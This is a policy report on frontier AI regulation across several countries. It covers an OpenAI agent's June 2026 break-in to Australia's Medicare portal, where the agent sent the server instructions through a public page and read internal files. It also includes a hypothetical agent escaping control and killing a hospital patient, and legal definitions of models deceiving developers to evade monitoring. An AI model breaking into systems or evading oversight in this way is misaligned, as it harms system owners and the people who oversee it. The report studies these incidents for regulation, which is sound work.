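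Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, began to reverse this in July 2026. On 15 July he set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate new national standards, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) presents the standards as a way to speed up approvals while checking energy, water and safety requirements and protecting artists. Parliament created a joint select committee on AI in August. The government did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites, so the breach cannot have caused either step, but it did change what the government and the committee later proposed.

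#### How the agent got in

The breach happened on 18 June 2026, or 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it partly from almost 100 pages of emails and texts the government released in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system.

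OpenAI later said that the agent found a way to send the server instructions through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

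The news took three months to reach the prime minister's office:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of past agent runs.
- On 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency behind Medicare, keeps for tips from the public.
- On 11 September, about 36 hours later, the agency's staff noticed the email.
- On 15 September, they confirmed the flaw, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline.
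- On 19 September, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out.

A duty to report incidents promptly would have addressed the four-week delay between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email, but not the first eight weeks, when OpenAI had apparently not noticed what its agent had done. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents during training and tests. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of delay, which a fixed contact point for AI incidents might have reduced.

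#### The inquiry and the promised law

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the joint committee on 6 October. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts before it told anyone, but now thought it better to report with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have found the breach without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents. Kwon said the company would welcome mandatory reporting.

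In a letter to Albanese on 12 October, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted developers to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Developers could avoid that requirement by training their models elsewhere, as most do.

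The government's plan of 10 November would be harder to avoid, because it would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for these companies: securing their models during development and use, managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation, reporting incidents rapidly, publishing safety frameworks and keeping up with new standards. A new regulator, with technical help from the AI Safety Institute, could impose "significant penalties".

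Australia's proposed duty to allow independent evaluation would go further than California's SB 53, but ministers published no draft law, threshold or starting date. They expected to give details by the end of 2026 and introduce legislation in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company if its model does harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to identify a person who intended the break-in, which is difficult when an AI agent chose the method itself. The federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation.

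The committee's final report followed in late November, with 46 recommendations. It calls for evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside a laboratory, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Developers that train abroad could meet the same requirement through the network of AI safety institutes and related bodies. That would be a new role for the network, whose members have no right to examine a model.

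The committee also wants to bar regulators from penalising companies using the information they must report about possible unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently. The protection should make companies more willing to report. But in the Medicare case nearly everything the government first knew came from OpenAI, so under this rule a regulator would have had to build its case from the portal's own logs.

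Australia's decision to regulate is hard to attribute to Washington. Before the announcement, policy experts said that tougher AI laws would add to tensions with the United States over Australia's ban on social media for teenagers, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Albanese announced them anyway. He cited the US midterm elections in support, arguing that they had shown what happens to AI companies without public consent. The industry's objections are a documented domestic cause of the earlier decision to drop the guardrails, although they would also have suited a government worried about Washington.

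### Did the most dependent allies regulate least?

Whether these countries support the theory that dependence on the United States discourages AI regulation depends on how dependence is measured. If the measure is military protection, Japan, with its mild law, fits the theory, but the other three mostly contradict it. The United States stations tens of thousands of troops in Japan and South Korea, and nothing comparable in Canada or Australia. South Korea also faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, so it is probably the most dependent of the four, yet it is the only one with safety duties on frontier models in force. Canada needs American troops least and has no such duties.

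Measuring dependence on the United States by trade gives a different result. Canada sends most of its exports there and has the lightest regime of the four, as the theory would predict. The comparison covers only four countries and its result changes with the measure, so it cannot support a general rule.

The countries are also hard to rank by how much they regulate. South Korea has a law with a high threshold and a grace period, while Australia has a more demanding plan that is not yet binding. If Washington's influence works mainly on enforcement, South Korea could keep its law and still yield to Washington by enforcing it weakly. It is too early to tell in the Act's first year whether this is happening.

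Policy changes within one country are more informative, because the country's alliance with the United States stays roughly the same. Australia rejected binding rules in December 2025 and promised them in November 2026. It was equally dependent on Washington on both dates, and the Trump administration was hostile to foreign regulation throughout. Dependence therefore did not prevent the change, though Australia could still weaken its plan before the bill reaches parliament. Canada moved away from binding rules, but its change coincided with both a new prime minister and a new American policy, so the causes are much harder to separate.

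Statutes and ministers' speeches are also unlikely to reveal foreign pressure, since a government has little reason to admit in them that it gave in. Better evidence would be a trade or defence negotiation in which American officials objected to a particular AI rule and the ally then removed it. Australia's bill may provide a clearer test in 2027, because the government has already announced the six duties and outsiders will be able to see which ones it keeps.

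## What different rules mean for a frontier developer

A company that releases a frontier model in several countries has to follow several of these regimes. Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using slightly more than 10^26 operations. In January 2027 it releases the model in California, New York, the EU, the UK and South Korea. It has signed all of the EU's Code of Practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have. No federal law adds safety duties, though the company may volunteer for up to a month of government vetting.

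### The rules side by side

The California entries come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The New York entries come from the introduced version of the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The EU entries assume that the company follows the Code.

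| Place | What triggers the duties | What the company publishes or files | First incident report | Who can inspect | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Training above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; report on each new model; summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Nobody under this law | $1 million per violation |
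| New York | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Nobody under this law | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU | Training above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Framework and model report for the AI Office; public summary of training content; copyright policy; technical documents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office, or experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
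| UK | No frontier AI law | Nothing | No duty | UK AISI, if the company agrees | None |
| South Korea | Training above 10^26 operations, possibly with further risk criteria | Results of risk management, for the science ministry | Deadlines left to the ministry's notice | Science ministry can investigate the company | Fines, suspended during the grace period |

The EU could fine this company up to $60 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation, so a careless developer could owe several million dollars, but it would need 60 violations at the full rate to match the EU maximum. Only the EU's AI Office has a clear right to examine the model's weights.

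Both states count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below 10^26 operations by splitting its training into stages.

### One framework and several filings

The company can write most of its safety framework once for California and New York. California lists ten subjects to cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous and the security of unreleased weights. New York lists the same ten but requires developers to describe them "in detail", a phrase missing from California's list. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the similarity could ease compliance for companies operating in several states.

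The EU asks for more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company must sort risks into tiers and justify which it considers acceptable. It must estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model. Each new edition needs a version number and a list of changes.

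It is probably easiest to start from the European text and check it against the states' ten subjects. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template with a key showing which parts come from the Code or the AI Act. The company has probably done some of the work already. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who compared developers' public frameworks with the Code in 2025 and found that they agreed on a great deal.

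If the company publishes its European document in the United States, the attorneys general of California and New York can enforce each extra promise it contains about catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer might recommend two documents, a detailed one for Brussels and a shorter one for the public.

The filings are harder to combine. In rough order, the company has to do the following:

- **At least two weeks before release**, it finishes its framework for the EU. It also has to do this within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model.
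- **Before release**, it sends the AI Office a model report on the risks it found and how it reduced them, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. It files its disclosure statement in New York, with its main owners and three contacts, and pays a share of the new office's costs. It also needs a representative in South Korea.
- **By release day**, it publishes its transparency report for the two states and its summary of training content for the EU.
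- **After release**, it sends each state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months. It reviews its framework at least once a year and publishes any major change, with reasons, within 30 days.

The company would do some of this work anyway. Developers usually publish a system card, a technical document describing a new model's abilities and tests, and both states accept it as the transparency report if it contains the required information. None of the five places requires the company to get official approval before release. In the UK the company files nothing, though it would probably let UK AISI test the model before release if Washington did not object.

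No regulator in the example has to accept another country's filing in place of its own. California and New York can accept an incident report made under a federal law with equivalent or stricter requirements, though New York would still ask for a copy. Congress has not passed such a law, and neither state's law offers the same option for a report made in Brussels.

Technical standards are more promising. Both states require a developer to explain how its framework incorporates international standards, and the Code says its signatories may be able to rely on them. If standards bodies agreed on how to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, the company could cite one set of results in all three places. The network of AI safety institutes has begun that work with its guidance on automated tests, but has not covered agents or how to interpret results.

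### A serious incident and its deadlines

At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, the company's engineers discover that an agent running on its model has escaped its user's control. The agent has disabled the systems of an IT supplier that serves hospitals in all five places. One patient in France has died as a result, and others are still in danger. The company's deadlines would be as follows:

| Deadline | Who hears from the company | Reason |
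|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 February, 9 a.m. | An appropriate police or public safety authority | 24-hour rule in California and New York for imminent danger |
| Wednesday 3 February | EU AI Office | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. | New York's new AI office | 72-hour rule |
| Saturday 6 February | EU AI Office | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
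| Thursday 11 February | EU AI Office | Ten days for a death |
| Tuesday 16 February | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15-day rule |
| Every four weeks until the incident is over | EU AI Office | Updates |
| Within 60 days of the end of the incident | EU AI Office | Final report |

The follow-up deadlines come from the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), which compares companies' practices with the official rules. The UK's frontier AI policy adds no deadline, and South Korea's deadline depends on the ministry's notice. Other laws, such as those on personal data, could add deadlines in any of these places.

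The two-day deadline is open to dispute. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it applies to a "serious and irreversible" disruption, and the company might argue that a hospital outage that ends after a weekend is not irreversible. If that argument held, the company's next EU deadline would be Saturday. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open. A company that waits for the later deadline risks the Commission reading "irreversible" differently.

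The reporting periods can also start at different times. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. ALLAI says the EU's two days start when the company becomes aware of the disruption, and that the duty also covers disruption the company reasonably suspects its model caused. If an engineer suspects the agent on Friday but the team doesn't confirm it until Monday, the New York and EU deadlines may fall earlier than the table shows.

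The EU asks for much more information than California. California requires the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. The EU's Code calls for the chain of events, the people affected, the model's part in it, the corrective action and a root cause analysis. The company can hardly know all that by the time the first report is due, which is presumably why the Code provides for updates. The sensible course is to write one report for the earliest deadline and send a version to every regulator and to UK AISI.

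The hospital case is easy to classify because somebody died. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal hurt nobody and did little damage, and a similar breach in California would probably not have to be reported. Under both states' laws, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm has to reach the catastrophic level, which for property means more than $1 billion. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count without injuring anyone, but only if the model's behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

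The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably also have fallen outside these definitions, unless the agents' behaviour met the test for deception. In the EU, either event might count as a serious cybersecurity breach if it happened to a European organisation. For the incidents that have alarmed governments in 2026, whether the law requires a report at all matters more than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days.

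### How often companies have held models back

The best evidence on how European rules affect releases comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

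The study found that the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. A press account, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), gives the EU figure as "at least" 11 per cent. The study's total of 68 cases seems to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11 per cent of the 375 releases is about 41 and 7 per cent is about 26. A model delayed or withheld in both would therefore appear twice.

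Meta accounts for a good part of the delayed or withheld releases, with about 26 per cent of its own affected in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. The other three companies' combined EU rate must therefore be below 11 per cent.

The delays rarely affected the best model available. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Even then, European developers could build products with the model through its programming interface on the same day as Americans.

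Delays have also become less common. In the first five months of 2026, the researchers found no publicly released model that the companies had delayed or withheld in either place. They suggest that the companies may have built better compliance departments and have more reason to sell widely, and that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

#### Why the releases were late

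The researchers attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The summary gives no cause for the other three. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. It caused more trouble for images, audio and live video than for text.

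The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so the laws themselves don't easily explain the gap between them. The researchers think the gap probably arose because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to language models. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute that policymakers should take delays into account when they design and apply AI rules. If the researchers are right about the cause, faster guidance could reduce some of the delays without weakening privacy.

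The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release. This offers limited reassurance, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period and the Commission could not enforce them until after it ended. According to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers cautioned that enforcement could still create barriers. A future edition could test this by comparing the EU with the UK, which has no equivalent law. If delays rose in the EU after August 2026 and stayed low in the UK, the AI Act would be a plausible cause.

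#### What the figures leave out

The researchers call their attributions tentative, and say that regulation was the primary cause in those 56 cases but not necessarily the only one. Public sources are likely to include companies' own explanations, and a company has reason to blame a regulator for a delay it could have avoided. The study received extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

The headline rates count short delays and permanent refusals together, and they give minor models the same weight as flagships. They also compare release dates only with the United States, so no delay would appear in the study if a company postponed a launch everywhere to finish its European paperwork, or changed a model worldwide to suit European law. The real effect of regulation could be larger than the 11 per cent figure, although the effect on people who want the best model has been smaller.

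All four companies are American, which also complicates the comparison. A company may launch at home first because its staff, customers and language are there. The study includes some of these reasons among its non-regulatory causes, but they may not appear in public sources.

Washington can cause delays too, as its June 2026 export order showed. The researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

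### Costs, and who bears them

Because the rules are fragmented, the company in the example has to monitor several thresholds, fill in different forms and track at least four incident deadlines. Latham & Watkins warn that the Code's instructions on compliance and audit structures may conflict with how a company is already organised. Changing who signs off on a model's risks can be more disruptive than filling in another form.

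Nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of what this costs a frontier developer. The nearest figures are these:

- *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 people about preparing for the AI Act. Forty-seven per cent, or seven of them, spent less than ten hours a month on regulatory obligations such as the Act and data protection law. They were not frontier developers, and the sample is tiny.
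- ACT | The App Association, a trade association, reports that six in ten technology start-ups and smaller companies in the EU and UK face delayed access to frontier models. Nearly 60 per cent of developers there report delays to their own launches, and more than a third have removed or downgraded features to comply with the rules.
- The Computer & Communications Industry Association's estimate of $600 billion in federal savings covers much more than frontier AI.

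The last two come from groups that lobby for technology companies. ACT's figures don't necessarily contradict the GovAI study, because a start-up that waited for one model out of dozens could truthfully report delayed access. But the survey measures how many companies have ever experienced a delay, while the study measures how many releases are delayed, so the study is the better source on how often models arrive late.

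Whether this work favours large firms depends on where each law sets its threshold. If the company had $400 million in revenue instead of $2 billion, it would not need a safety framework or risk summaries in California or New York, or an anonymous channel for whistleblowers in California. It would still have to publish basic facts about each model and report critical incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

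In the EU, the smaller company would have the same duties as before and could be fined up to €15 million. The Code allows simpler compliance for small and some medium-sized companies, but one with $400 million in revenue would probably be too big to qualify. The complaint about large firms is partly justified here, and could become more so. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. They warn that within a few years hundreds of models could exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, most of them well behind the frontier.

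The proposed remedies are to raise the threshold, let companies contest it quickly, or take account of what a model can do. The EU could adopt any of these without asking less of the largest developers. A smaller company that trains a model with 10^25 operations has spent a great deal on computing, so the compliance work alone is unlikely to keep it out of the market. The stronger concern is that a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model has to find out whether the rules apply to it.

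### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Companies can spread the rules when making one product to the strictest standard is cheaper than making several, and governments can spread them by copying EU law. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter hope for something like this, calling the chapter the best framework of its kind and a possible starting point for global standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also thought it might show which practices will shape expectations elsewhere.

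The effect on companies should be strong for duties such as testing and security, and weak for duties such as publishing and reporting. The company in the example trains one model, so if it tests that model thoroughly for the AI Office, it has the results for everyone. It also cannot protect the weights against theft in Europe while leaving the same weights exposed in Texas. But it can easily publish a summary for one market, send a report to one regulator or switch off a feature in one country. It can often exclude a country entirely by changing a setting, without the separate production line a carmaker would need to sell a different car.

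The GovAI study supports this distinction. When Meta withheld models from the EU, it treated European law as a reason to separate its markets, which is the opposite of the Brussels effect. Data protection was particularly awkward because the objection concerned the training itself. A company that has trained on disputed data cannot remove the data from the model for European customers alone, so it has to defend the training, retrain the model or stay out of the EU market.

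Enforcement seems to have done more than the text of the law to get developers to publish training-data summaries. Before August 2026, some developers held them back. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, from the advocacy group Open Future, suggests that they were buying time and waiting for someone else to go first. On 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, many of them new, and estimated that about 20 were still missing. Readers everywhere can see a published summary, so some benefit did spread beyond Europe, but only after the Commission could fine companies for withholding one.

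Sixteen developers promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, over a year before the Code, so the idea probably did not originate in Brussels. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, and said it was requiring them because reporting was inconsistent. Anthropic wrote a proposal for a transparency law that it said could work at state, federal or international level. According to CSIS, the proposal left out security measures for the model, which nearly every government text includes.

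MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that negotiators replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's. The most direct copying between governments in the example was therefore between two US states, rather than from Europe. CSIS doubts that the EU exported its approach at all.

The EU's influence is easier to see in the details of how a company works. Its Code is the most specific of the texts, so a developer that wants a single framework has good reason to start there, as METR did with its template. The Code's two-day deadline can also become the company's practical deadline everywhere. Both effects depend on the company choosing to sell in Europe.

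### Looking for lenient rules

A company gains little by moving to avoid strict rules if those rules apply wherever it offers its models. The EU's duties apply to any model on its market, wherever the developer trained it, and New York's apply to models developed, deployed or operating in the state. Moving from San Francisco to Austin would not change the example company's duties under either set of rules.

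Rules that depend on where training takes place are much easier to avoid. British copyright law and the Australian committee's proposal on early access for security agencies both have this weakness. A government that wants to reach foreign developers therefore has to base its rules on where a model is sold or used.

The remaining option is to stay out of a strict market or enter it late, as some companies have done. A commentary in Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's video tool Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and some Apple features among the products that reached Europe late, and blamed European laws for all the delays. The GovAI researchers found other causes in at least nine of the cases they studied, so a late launch alone doesn't show that a company was avoiding a rule. There were no delays in early 2026, which suggests that the large developers now consider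 the EU and UK worth the trouble.

Companies have more choice over how they comply than over where they must comply. Meta, for example, refused to sign the Code, so it has to show the AI Office in other ways that it complies.

The company in the example would avoid fewer obligations by skipping the EU than the length of the European rules suggests. It could drop the model report and the summary of training content, and it would no longer risk a $60 million fine. It would still need a safety framework, risk assessments and incident reporting for California and New York, and would still have to protect the model's weights. It would also give up all customers in the EU's 27 countries.
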